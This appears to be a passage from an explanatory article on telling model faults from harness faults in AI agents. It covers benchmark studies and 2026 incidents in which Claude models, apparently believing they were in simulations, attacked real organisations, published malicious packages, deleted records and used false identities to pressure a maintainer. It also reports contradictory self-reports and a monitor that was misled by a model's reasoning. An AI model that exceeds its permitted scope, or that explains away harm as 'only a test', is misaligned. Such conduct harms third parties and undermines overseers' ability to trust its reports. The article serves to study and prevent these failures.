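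Outsiders can't verify the percentages without Anthropic's request logs. The company also said that it never reduces quality because of high demand. The three bugs make deliberate reductions less necessary to explain the complaints, but don't rule out such reductions.

### Bugs that look like bad training

The cause of odd output can't be determined from the output alone. In autumn 2025, Codex sometimes switched to another language mid-answer. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025), an account from OpenAI's Codex team, attributes this to a bug in the software that restricts which tokens the model may produce. The team estimated that it affected less than 0.25% of sessions.

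In April 2026, a Codex user noticed that the model kept adding the word "goblin" to code and explanations. According to *The Goblin Incident* (Vaughan, 2026), OpenAI traced the habit, which affected models from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5, to reinforcement learning, though it might have looked like another software bug. OpenAI's explanation shows that companies don't always blame the surrounding software, even though doing so can protect a model's reputation.

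A user can test for a harness fault by running the same model in another harness. The problem should disappear if the original harness caused it and persist if the model learned it in training. A fault in the company's servers could also appear in both harnesses, so this test can't distinguish it from a change in the model.

The comparison could have helped users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes the reported problems to three changes to its agent products and says that direct access to the models was unaffected. On 4 March, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning. From 26 March, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had made its choices. The bug passed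 human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test.

The last change, on 16 April, was an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. Weeks of testing had found no problem with it. Engineers later removed lines from the system prompt to measure each line's effect, and one evaluation showed that this instruction lowered performance by 3%. One drop among many evaluations could be due to chance, but this one appeared in both models they tested. This counterfactual re-run changed one part of the input and kept the model the same, so it is stronger evidence than the timing of complaints.

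When an agent's code is public, outsiders can inspect it as well as compare the agent's answers. In October 2025, Tibo reported that the Codex team had found several small problems but no single large cause for users' complaints. Fitch's *Ghost in the Codex Machine* describes another fault that was already present during that investigation and remained after it. Programs started by Codex could receive different settings from those in the user's own command line. They could then fall back to another way of running without giving a clear error message.

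The fault appeared only in released versions of Codex and only on some computers, so developers testing an unreleased version could have missed it. It first reached users on 1 October 2025, and Fitch reported it on 8 January 2026 with a cause and a way to reproduce it. Fitch has an interest in taking credit for the discovery, but the bug report and the code for the fix are public, so anyone can check the diagnosis.

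## Studies that separate model faults from harness faults

A benchmark usually records only whether an agent completed a task. Suppose a coding agent has to fix a function that misreads dates, and its fix fails the benchmark's test. The failure could have at least four causes, and each needs a different repair.

| What happened | Repair |
|---|---|
| The model wrote a fix that mishandles leap years | Retrain the model |
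| The model wrote a correct fix, but the harness cut off the end of the file when saving it | Repair the harness |
| The fix is correct, but the test machine lacks a package that the code needs | Rebuild the environment |
| The fix is correct, but the test expects an error message whose wording the task never mentioned | Correct the benchmark |

Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by labelling failures, by reading logs and by swapping one component while keeping the others.

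### A taxonomy of 41 failures

*Model or Harness*, a paper from July 2026, offers a common scheme for deciding who should repair what. It gives each of 41 kinds of failure two labels. The first, the "edge", is the link between two components where the failure began. The components include the model, harness, user, tools, memory and environment. The second, the "fault side", is the component that needs repair. A fault in the model calls for more training, and a fault in the harness calls for changes to the surrounding software. If the fault is in the environment or the grader, the test needs to be redesigned.

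Knowing which link a failure arose in isn't enough to tell which component needs repair. The Gemini-CLI bug with the vanishing words arose between the model and the harness, and the harness needed the repair because the model's text was valid. If the model had instead broken a format that the harness clearly specified, the link would be the same, but the model would be at fault.

A harder case comes from Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, a large project that runs many agents on the same benchmarks. One of these, AssistantBench, instructs agents to return a blank answer if they can't find the information. The harness added a conflicting instruction to return an answer and set a separate field to "false". Some models then put an explanation of why they had no answer in the answer field, which lowered their scores. The following classification is an illustration,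 not the taxonomy's own:

1. Describe the visible failure. The grader received an explanation where it expected a blank.
2. Find the earliest point at which something was wrong. The instructions already conflicted before the model wrote anything.
3. Choose the link. One instruction came from the harness and the other from the benchmark, so the link is between the harness and the environment.
4. Choose the fault side. The benchmark's format applies to every agent, so it makes more sense to change this one harness.
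5. Test the label. Remove the harness's instruction and run the tasks again. If the models now return blanks, the label has good support.

The fourth step involves a decision as well as a fact, because the benchmark's designers could have solved the problem too, by making the grader read the "false" field.

#### What a kappa of 0.76 means

The researchers also tested whether language models could apply the categories. Of four frontier models, the best reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.76 against human labels. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

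κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance. If chance would produce 20% agreement, a kappa of 0.76 corresponds to about 81% observed agreement.

Correcting for chance can lower an agreement score considerably. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) used a language model to decide which of 45 failure patterns occurred in each research run. The model was right 84.6% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.53. Together, these figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement about two-thirds of the time.

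A kappa of 0.76 is good evidence that a model can use the categories much as the human labellers did, but it isn't evidence that either found the true cause. Both could make the same mistake, such as blaming whichever component produced the last error message. The figure also comes from the best of four judges, so a developer who picks another model should expect lower agreement.

An overall accuracy figure can also hide lower accuracy in particular languages. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tests agents in many languages and uses automatic labels to attribute failures to the agent, the translation or the grader. Fluent speakers confirmed about 90% of the labels they checked overall but only 68% for Japanese, where several failures attributed to the agent were actually translation errors.

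People don't always agree with each other either. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), two separate panels labelled 182 failed runs using 18 kinds of failure and reached a kappa of 0.66. The judge that scored 0.76 isn't necessarily better than people, because the two studies used different categories and runs. Finding exactly where a run went wrong seems much harder than categorizing the failure. According to *AgenTracer*, reasoning models generally identify the responsible agent or step in a failed multi-agent run less than 10% of the time.

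### Agent errors and defective tasks

Separating model faults from harness faults is easier after checking whether the task was fair. In *Verifying the Verifiers*, Hu, Shukla and Huang had people sort failures on a software engineering benchmark into agent errors and task defects, such as ambiguous instructions, unreliable tests and broken environments. The annotators agreed closely (kappa = 0.929).

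Hu and colleagues then built AutoTriage, which uses a language model to investigate each failure. They tried three models with three levels of access: reading a transcript, exploring the files, or also running code and tests. GPT-5.2 Codex did best when it could run code, agreeing with the human labels at a kappa of 0.833. Running code did not help every model equally.

The weaker judges erred consistently towards blaming the task, and wrote plausible defences of the agent instead of finding the root cause. A developer who used such a judge to discard unfair tasks would also discard genuine errors that the model should learn from. Blaming the model when the task is at fault is harmful too, because training would then penalise correct work, as with the corrupted rewards in the formal models.

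A second version of *Verifying the Verifiers*, which covers 158 human-labelled cases from two benchmarks, reports that the rate of task defects varied significantly between the benchmarks. A developer therefore can't assume that the share of defective tasks measured on one benchmark applies to another.

AutoTriage also doesn't separate model faults from harness faults. Its "agent errors" could come from either, so a developer who reads one as a model error may retrain the model when a better file editor would have fixed the problem. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) handles part of this problem by counting a task as broken if the harness blocks its completion. It diagnoses the agent only after removing broken tasks and grading errors. Its two language-model annotators disagreed about 74 of 150 runs even with a written codebook, and people had to review all 74.

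Comparing several agents on the same task takes less work and can hint at where the fault lies. *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026) reports that when every agent failed a task in the same way, the task was often at fault. Some task descriptions didn't match the values the grader expected, and some comparisons were so strict that they rejected acceptable answers. The agents' performance recovered once these tasks were corrected. But the agents sometimes shared a real weakness, so a unanimous failure is only a reason to examine the task more closely.

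### Inspecting the logs

Kapoor and colleagues tested nine models on nine benchmarks in 21,730 runs. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for particular behaviours, and checked a sample of the results by hand.

In roughly 40% of failed tasks, the agent met at least one obstacle in its surroundings, such as a crashed browser, a missing file or software it couldn't load. These obstacles may not have caused all of those failures, because an agent can work around a crashed browser and then fail for another reason. On two of the three benchmarks, agents also violated an explicit instruction in their final answer in more than 60% of failed tasks, so some failures probably had both problems.

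Kapoor and colleagues also used the logs to find a fault that made an agent look better than it was. The prompt for an agent supplied with TAU-bench, a customer service benchmark, included real test cases among its examples. The researchers discovered this only after paying for the runs, and they excluded that agent's results. A study of failures alone would miss such a fault, because the leaked examples help the agent succeed.

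AssistantBench's instruction not to guess affected models differently. Some, including Claude Opus 4.1, withheld correct answers, apparently because they weren't sure they had found enough evidence. This explanation comes from reading the logs, and confirming it would require running the same models without the instruction.

### Changing only the interface

In an early experiment of this kind, *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the same model, GPT-4 Turbo, and changed the software through which it read and edited code. Their interface had simple commands for searching files, viewing 100 lines at a time and replacing a range of lines. It also rejected any edit that introduced a serious syntax error and showed the model what was wrong.

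On 300 tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, the model solved 18.0% with this interface and 11.0% with an ordinary Linux command line, a gain of 7 percentage points. The paper also reports a gain of 10.7 points, but that figure compares the full interface, which includes a worked demonstration, with a command line that had none. Without a demonstration on either side, the scores were 16.3% and 7.3%. A third comparison, 12.5% against 3.8% on the full benchmark, is even less suitable for measuring the interface because the weaker system used a different model, Claude 3 Opus, and couldn't interact with a computer at all.

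The absolute scores are far below those of current agents, but the experiment's design is still useful. The team also changed one part of the interface at a time.

| Version of the interface | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Full interface | 18.0% |
| No syntax check on edits | 15.0% |
| No edit command | 10.3% |
| No search command | 15.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| Whole file shown instead of 100 lines | 12.7% |
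| Ordinary command line only | 11.0% |

The model did worse with a badly designed search command than with none. When the command showed results one at a time, the model tended to look through every match, which used up its budget or context space. The smaller differences are uncertain, since 3 points is only nine tasks.

These results also show that the contributions of the parts can't be added up. Removing the edit command alone lowered the score by 7.7 points, slightly more than replacing the whole interface with a command line did. Adding the losses from removing search (2.3 points) and from showing whole files (5.3) gives 15.3 points, more than twice the 7-point gap between the full interface and the command line. The losses overlap because the parts depend on each other. For instance, the edit command uses the line numbers that the file viewer displays.

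### Changing the model and the harness

An experiment that changes only the harness can't show whether another model would respond the same way. *When Agents Fail* therefore combined four models with four harnesses and ran each pair four times on every task. It measured how many tasks each pair solved and how often a run ended properly, meaning it stopped normally and left output the grader could read, whether or not that output was correct. The table gives some results for 45 difficult SWE-bench tasks.

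| Measure | Model | OpenCode harness | Codex CLI harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | MiniMax M3 | 62.8% | 30.6% |
| Tasks solved | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.2% | 36.1% |
| Runs that ended properly | Kimi K2.7 | 95.0% | 39.4% |
| Runs that ended properly | Qwen3.6 | 88.9% | 98.3% |

A developer who used only OpenCode would conclude that MiniMax was almost twice as good as DeepSeek. With Codex CLI, DeepSeek did better. Its lead was only ten runs out of 180 and could be due to chance, but MiniMax's 32-point drop from OpenCode to Codex CLI is much too large to be chance. Similarly, Codex CLI looks unreliable with Kimi and excellent with Qwen.

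The effect of one component can depend on another, which statisticians call an interaction. *When Agents Fail* measures this by predicting each model-harness pair's result from the model's average and the harness's average, then calculating how far the actual result differs. On the SWE-bench tasks, Kimi with Codex CLI ended properly 17.6 points less often than predicted from the three models tested on all six benchmarks. On LOCA-Bench, which tests agents with very long inputs, the same pair ended properly 14.4 points more often than predicted. The difference averaged 0.1 points across all six benchmarks, so an overall figure would have hidden both effects.

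Some differences still held across pairings of models and harnesses. OpenCode had the best overall score for supporting all the models, and it stayed first when the researchers left out any one model or benchmark. DeepSeek's runs ended properly 91% to 94% of the time, on average, with every harness. Such averages can help a developer choose one harness for several models, but they are a poor basis for explaining why a particular model and harness failed together.

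A plausible explanation for why a model fails with a particular harness can also be wrong. On ClawMark, a benchmark of office work, Kimi scored 70 out of 100 with the OpenCode harness but only about 12 with either Codex CLI or Pi CLI, although nearly all of those low-scoring runs ended properly. Kimi sometimes planned an action in its reasoning and then produced neither a tool call nor any text. These missing actions explain very little of the gap, even though they occurred in 40.5% of runs with Pi CLI and never with OpenCode, because the affected Pi CLI runs scored less than 1.3 points below the other Pi CLI runs.

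Swapping one harness for another changes the prompts, tools and memory management at once. The result can show that something in the harness matters, but finding out which part requires smaller changes, like those in the SWE-agent experiment. Keeping the model the same can also be difficult. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model without changing its name, and that some intermediaries serve differently compressed versions of it.

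Kapoor and colleagues also found interactions between model and harness, although they compared fewer harnesses. On a web navigation benchmark, Claude models did better with a harness called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct.

### When blame can't be divided

This example uses invented numbers and the earlier agent that archives invoices and then deletes the originals. Harness X waits until the copy is finished before it replies. Harness Y replies "accepted" at once, and 40% of its copies later fail. Model A always checks the archive before deleting anything, while Model B deletes the originals after any reply that isn't an error. The table gives the share of runs that lose the invoices.

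| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0% | 0% |
| Model B | 0% | 40% |

Only the combination of Model B and Harness Y loses invoices, and replacing either one prevents every loss. If responsibility is measured by the share of losses that a replacement prevents, the model and the harness are each 100% responsible, for a total of 200%.

Another way to assign blame is to start with the safe pair, Model A and Harness X, and swap in Model B and Harness Y one at a time. The failure appears only when both are in place, so whichever is swapped in second gets all the blame. Averaging the two orders assigns 50% to each, but the same is true of any failure that needs both components, so the 50% gives no information about whether the model was careless or the harness misleading.

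Averages over a whole experiment don't solve the problem. In the table, Model B loses invoices in 20% of runs on average and Model A in none, so the models differ by 20 points, as do the harnesses. Adding a third harness that works as well as X reduces the average difference between the models to 13.3 points, while Harness Y is still 20 points worse than the others. The model's share of the blame drops from 50% to 40%, although neither Model B nor Harness Y has changed.

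The same thing happens with real data. In *When Agents Fail*, the share of Kimi's SWE-bench runs with OpenCode that ended properly was 14.4 points above the prediction when the calculation included three models, and 18.2 points above when the calculation included four.

Dividing a loss between the model and the harness by percentage makes sense if their effects add up. Suppose the losses were 0% for Model A with Harness X, 10% for A with Y, 30% for B with X and 40% for B with Y. Switching from A to B adds 30 points with either harness, and switching from X to Y adds 10 points with either model, so it would be reasonable to attribute three-quarters of the 40% loss to the model. Testers need all four results to know whether the effects add up.

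Real failures can often be fixed in more than one way. *DoVer* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, found that different changes could each make the same failed task succeed. It concludes that asking which single agent or step is to blame is often the wrong question, and that a diagnosis based only on logs is an untested hypothesis.

The restoration test has the same limit. Model B passes because, with Harness X, it deletes only invoices that are safely in the archive. But Model A, which is more careful, coped with Harness Y, so Model B may still need repair.

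Developers can still choose a repair by comparing what each one costs and which other failures it would prevent. Making Harness Y wait for the copy to finish would protect every model that uses the harness. Training Model B to check the archive would protect invoices in any other harness that replies too early. Since nobody can recover a deleted invoice that has no copy, both repairs are probably worth making.

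## The 2026 security tests that reached real systems

In 2026, Anthropic discovered that its Claude models had attacked real organisations during security tests that were meant to run inside a closed simulation. The models were told in their instructions that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected. A false description of a model's surroundings is a fault in the interface layer, and Anthropic at first treated this fault as the main cause. It changed its diagnosis six weeks later, after re-running parts of the incidents and giving the models different information.

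### The four incidents

Anthropic began looking for such cases after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents. The review missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident among them. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

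All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve hidden data. The testing company Irregular built the environments. Every prompt stated that the model had no internet access, but none listed which systems it was allowed to attack. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking, as is usual when testers want to measure a model's full ability.

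| Model | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into a third party's system and read one person's data | It used up its token budget |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and in the worst run deleted records | In the worst run, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out while it was preparing another package |
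| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's systems | It recognised the company as real and stopped |

These exercises had other faults besides the open connection. The research model's practice target shut down automatically after 24 hours, leaving the model with a task it couldn't finish. Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to quit, but a misconfigured harness did not carry out the command. The model tried to quit seven more times. This was a failure of the action channel, because the run continued after the model had chosen to stop. But the harness fault did not make the model break into somebody else's machine afterwards.

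### The July diagnosis

In July, Anthropic judged the first three incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The models had been told to find the flag and had been told, falsely, that they were offline, so they concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they reached were simulated. Realistic practice networks are common in this kind of testing, so a target's realistic appearance is weak evidence that it is real. Anthropic was also somewhat reassured that the research model, the newest of the three, had stopped once it realised that its target was real.

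The same account contained evidence against this diagnosis. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that the company was real and carried on. Mythos 5 wrote early in its run that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then argued itself back into believing that everything was simulated, partly because the calendar showed 2026, which it took as proof of a staged environment. Anthropic acknowledged that a human participant who had to go this far would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise.

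By 31 August, Anthropic had moved to a mixed explanation. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to a failure of operational security and two alignment problems, and adds that the test set-up contributed to the models' behaviour. The full assessment of 9 September names the two problems as biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a task. It also withdraws Anthropic's earlier claims about what Claude had believed, because they rested "solely on what Claude said it believed".

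### Why the models' own statements were poor evidence

In July, Anthropic had relied on the reasoning that Claude models write out before they act. Mythos 5 regularly called the internet a simulation in that reasoning, so it seemed to be acting on a false belief. For the September assessment, Anthropic tested whether the model could recognise the evidence that the systems were real. It showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool return from the incident, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the returns to be evidence of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly labelled the evidence as real in three cases, or about 1% of its actions. It had treated 72% of the returns as part of the simulation and had not addressed whether the other 27% were real.

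These figures are not perfectly comparable, because Anthropic asked the copies a direct question, while nobody asked the model anything during the incident. The copies also hadn't seen the false statement about internet access. A model that had seen it should need more evidence, though not an unlimited amount, before concluding that the network is real. If the statement justified a starting probability of only 1% that the network was real, and each return was three times as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one, ten independent returns would raise the probability to 99.8%. The returns wouldn't be independent if a single, very thorough replica of the internet had produced them all, but such a replica would itself be improbable.

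Mythos 5's answers also changed without new evidence. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The rate fell to about 15% some 200 actions later and was near zero when the model published the package. It rose to about 40% after the harness replaced the long conversation with a summary. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question came as a private note that operators would not read (27% versus 13%).

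When the model said there was some chance of real harm, Anthropic then asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, the model took back its answer and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. At least one of the contradictory answers could not have been an honest report, but Anthropic found no sign in the written reasoning that the model was knowingly misleading anyone.

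Anthropic also used tools that translate the model's internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 explicitly referred to a simulation, a tool translated some of this activity as meaning that the environment was real. This is weak evidence that the model had unstated doubts about being in a simulation, because the tool can produce false explanations, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive.

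The written reasoning misled software as well as people. One of Anthropic's monitors, a language model that reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because it accepted the explanation that the targets were simulated. When the reasoning was removed, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### Changing one thing and running again

A counterfactual re-run avoids some of these problems because it measures what a model does. Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model could see, and let the model continue from there many times. In the longer re-runs, another Claude model supplied the tool results.

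| Model | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Technical signs that the network was real | It went outside the test about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | One line stating that the host was on the public internet | It never continued by the original route |
| Research model | A fictional name in place of the real company's | It stopped in 0% of re-runs instead of 5.5% |
| Research model | Permission to abandon a broken task | It always did so within four turns of its target failing |
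| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the company was years old | It accessed the company's site in 67% of re-runs instead of 69% |
| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | It accessed the site in 23%, almost always only to read |
| Opus 4.7 | An instruction to the model that access was prohibited | It never accessed the site |

#### Hints and plain statements

When Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 11% of re-runs without the hints and 88% with them. It still took the next step in about 45% of re-runs, with or without the hints. In one re-run, it wrote that the site looked real or was a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

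The plain statement worked much better, but in 22% of the re-runs the model still looked for a simulated way to publish the package. This could mean that Mythos 5 avoids real targets once it is sure they are real. In that case, its objective would rule out attacks on real companies, but it would need far too much evidence before doubting that a target was simulated.

As in the fog example, the model may also have given the harm too little weight. If so, a better estimate of whether the target was real would solve only part of the problem. In one follow-up, Mythos 5 put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered it to 1–2% or less when asked why it was going ahead. Even if the 5% was sincere, continuing would be reasonable only if attacking a real company were less than 20 times as bad as giving up on a practice exercise.

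Mythos 5 was also more likely to stop if it had seen an instruction recently. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of re-runs when the reminder was the last thing it read, 55% when there was one turn in between, and 40% when there were three. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent actions outweigh what it read earlier.

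#### A way out of a broken task

The research model behaved very differently when it was allowed to give up. Anthropic added an instruction saying that if the environment had failed, the model could end the task without penalty by using a specific command and giving a valid justification. It used the command in every re-run within four turns of discovering that its target was down. But when the re-runs started from a later point, with the model already debating whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns in only 40% of them.

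The lack of an exit was therefore probably one cause of the attack in the original run. But this doesn't mean the research model is safe without one. When Anthropic showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it left the real targets alone but always looked for simulated ones, and it might again have mistaken a real system for a practice target. The result also doesn't show that Mythos 5 would have quit if given an exit, because its practice target had not failed.

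The re-runs also weakened the encouraging part of the July account, that the research model had stopped by itself. When Anthropic replayed that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If each set of ten actions were an independent chance to stop, the model would stop within 100 actions about 43% of the time. If its decisions were strongly linked, it might never stop. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

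#### What the re-runs leave uncertain

Each re-run began partway through a transcript, so the model was continuing behaviour the transcript already contained. Anthropic warns that this may account for some of the bad behaviour, and that edited evidence and simulated tool returns can't fully reproduce the original environment. Language models graded most of the outputs, and staff couldn't check them all. Anthropic therefore trusts comparisons between conditions more than any single percentage. It examined only one transcript in depth for each of three models, and did not re-run the Opus 4.6 incident.

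Anthropic's re-runs leave another gap in applying the restoration test. They added information after the model had spent some time acting on the false statement, whereas the simplest correction would have been to remove that statement from the prompt and restart the exercise. In July, the company said that a prompt disclosing the internet connection might have changed Claude's behaviour, but these experiments don't establish whether it would have.

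### A containment failure, a model failure or both

Nobody disputes that the tests were badly contained. Anthropic says it relied largely on one layer of defence, the environment's configuration, when it needed several. Anthropic and Irregular did not properly check for internet access before the runs or watch the logs as they came in. Two of the affected organisations had not noticed the intrusions before Anthropic told them.

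Press coverage often focused on these lapses. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the disclosures raised new questions about how laboratories secure their test environments. In *5 Things To Know On Anthropic Claude Autonomous Hack*, Alspach (2026) asks whether stronger isolation is needed, but also writes that the models "managed to escape". By Anthropic's account, they used a connection that somebody had left open. An ordinary check of the network settings could have found this problem, whereas a model that breaks out calls for a stronger barrier.

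Even so, a containment failure doesn't explain why different models behaved so differently with the same information. Anthropic gave nine models the Mythos 5 transcript up to the point where Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 declined to take the next step every time, while Mythos 5 declined in about 23% of re-runs. But when given the research model's transcript, Opus 5 almost never declined. A model's good result in one incident is weak evidence of how it will behave in the others, as with the pairings of models and harnesses in the benchmark studies.

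Training also affected the behaviour. Anthropic had prepared some training tasks that were impossible to complete honestly and rewarded the model for accepting failure. It left these tasks out of the final version's training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made the model lazy, and its employees found that version of Mythos 5 more usable. Anthropic now calls leaving them out a mistake. A version trained with more of these tasks had a median score of 2 on a 10-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4 for the released model.

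Faulty training environments may also have contributed. In about 0.025% of its training episodes, Mythos 5 excused reckless or dishonest acts by saying, correctly, that the websites were simulated. Many of these tasks could not be solved as intended because of errors in the environment. Such faults could teach a model to push ahead whenever it suspects a simulation, and fixing the tasks later would not remove the habit. But the behaviour became less common as training went on, so training did not obviously reward it. Anthropic has not found a single root cause.

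The strongest reading is that the incidents required both failures. A sealed network would have prevented all four, and so would a model that stopped at the first good evidence that its targets were real. As with the lost invoices, assigning each side a percentage of the blame would be pointless. Anthropic took a similar position in September, describing the misconfiguration as the proximate cause, which then exposed a second failure in the models.

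The mix still differs from model to model. Opus 4.7 correctly identified its target as real but treated it as a permitted target because the company was reachable and had the right name. In 75% of follow-ups it answered that it was authorised, but when asked who had given permission, it answered every time that it was not. More realistic evidence couldn't correct that mistake, but an explicit limit in the prompt probably would have.

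### The British test with deliberate internet access

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar incident, but it had intentionally given its agents internet access so that they could download tools for a practice exercise. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

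In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. The runs weren't fully independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions that later agents found and used.

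This case is strong evidence that such behaviour doesn't require an accidental connection. However, it doesn't isolate the model's contribution, because AISI's exercise also had faults. In some runs, a misconfigured prompt led the agent to conclude that the task couldn't be solved within the permitted scope. The institute thinks this may have encouraged more extreme attempts, but agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, and nobody monitored the runs as they happened.

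#### Adding evidence to the agent's notes

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested how much evidence it would take to make the model stop. The AISI researchers took the harness's summary of the run from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious change and added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the situation.

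After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it returned to the task, it kept attacking in every sample, even with all 16 additions. The researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", and Mythos 5 still attacked in three of 25 samples. Five other models also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on how the question was worded, and for some models the gap was no longer clear when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real.

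These results seem worse than Anthropic's, in which one plain line stopped the original plan completely. The difference may be due to where the information appeared. Anthropic put its line in the latest tool return, while AISI put its additions in a long summary that also contained the model's earlier claims that the maintainer was simulated. AISI notes that operators would normally put scope limits in the instructions, where a model might give them more weight.

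Järviniemi and colleagues also found that Mythos 5 used bad arguments more often than the other models they compared. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as evidence that the maintainer was an AI agent, although many human programmers keep such files. All the clearly invalid arguments they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which they interpret as motivated reasoning. But a sincere, strongly held mistake could produce the same pattern, because the maintainer was real and any argument otherwise had to rely on poor evidence. A more decisive experiment would test the model where the mistaken conclusion would force it to abandon its task.

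#### Whether newer models are safer

AISI also tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outside party in 60% of samples, compared with 32% for GPT-6 Astra, 8% for Claude Opus 4.8, 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 1% or less for the other four. Those four included the newer Claude models Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

These newer models may have behaved well partly because they more often suspected that they were in an alignment test. GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate what it would do on a real network, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that the tool returns were fabricated. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own simulations. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, and Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about a third, but only when they had expressed the belief that at least part of the situation was fake.

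Researchers can't easily tell from a simulation whether a model has correctly recognised a test or is using the idea of a test as an excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. This seems sensible, because Mythos 5 gave the same reason when attacking real people.

### METR's outside review

So far, the detailed diagnoses have come from organisations with a stake in them. Anthropic trained the models, and AISI ran one of the tests that went wrong. The two also shared findings while working on the British case. Anthropic has published a lightly redacted transcript of the Mythos 5 incident, which lets others check part of its account, but most of the evidence remains private.

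METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, is supposed to fill this gap. Its agreement with Anthropic covers all four incidents, gives it access to transcripts from outside the period when they occurred, and lets employees share confidential information with it. The agreement was initially for eight weeks and could be extended. AISI was arranging a separate review and was still sharing transcripts with METR when its November investigation appeared. METR did not appear to have published findings from either review as of early December 2026.

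METR could use its access to settle several questions that outsiders can't. It could check Anthropic's graders against the raw transcripts, examine the Opus 4.6 incident in more depth, and re-run the exercises from the start with an accurate prompt.

### Changes to the tests

Anthropic paused its security tests after finding the incidents, then resumed them with a monitor that checks for attempts to leave the test environment and for unexpected internet access. The monitor blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the run and alerts a person. In a review of other recent internal tests, the company found no case in which a model had broken through its sandbox, the isolated computing environment around the test. It did find that models had used various misconfigurations, none of which led to external harm.

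Anthropic has also asked every outside organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to a set of practices:

- run tests without internet access by default, and verify this before each one
- have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision
- confirm that the task has a solution
- state in every prompt what is in and out of scope
- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and stop it if it leaves the permitted scope

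The company also recommends phrasing limits as instructions rather than as claims about the environment. "You do not have internet access" becomes false if someone misconfigures the network, but "You should not access the internet" still applies and gives a model that finds an open connection a reason not to use it. However, the reminder experiment suggests that a sentence at the start of a 30-hour run may have much less effect later on, so testers can't rely on wording alone.

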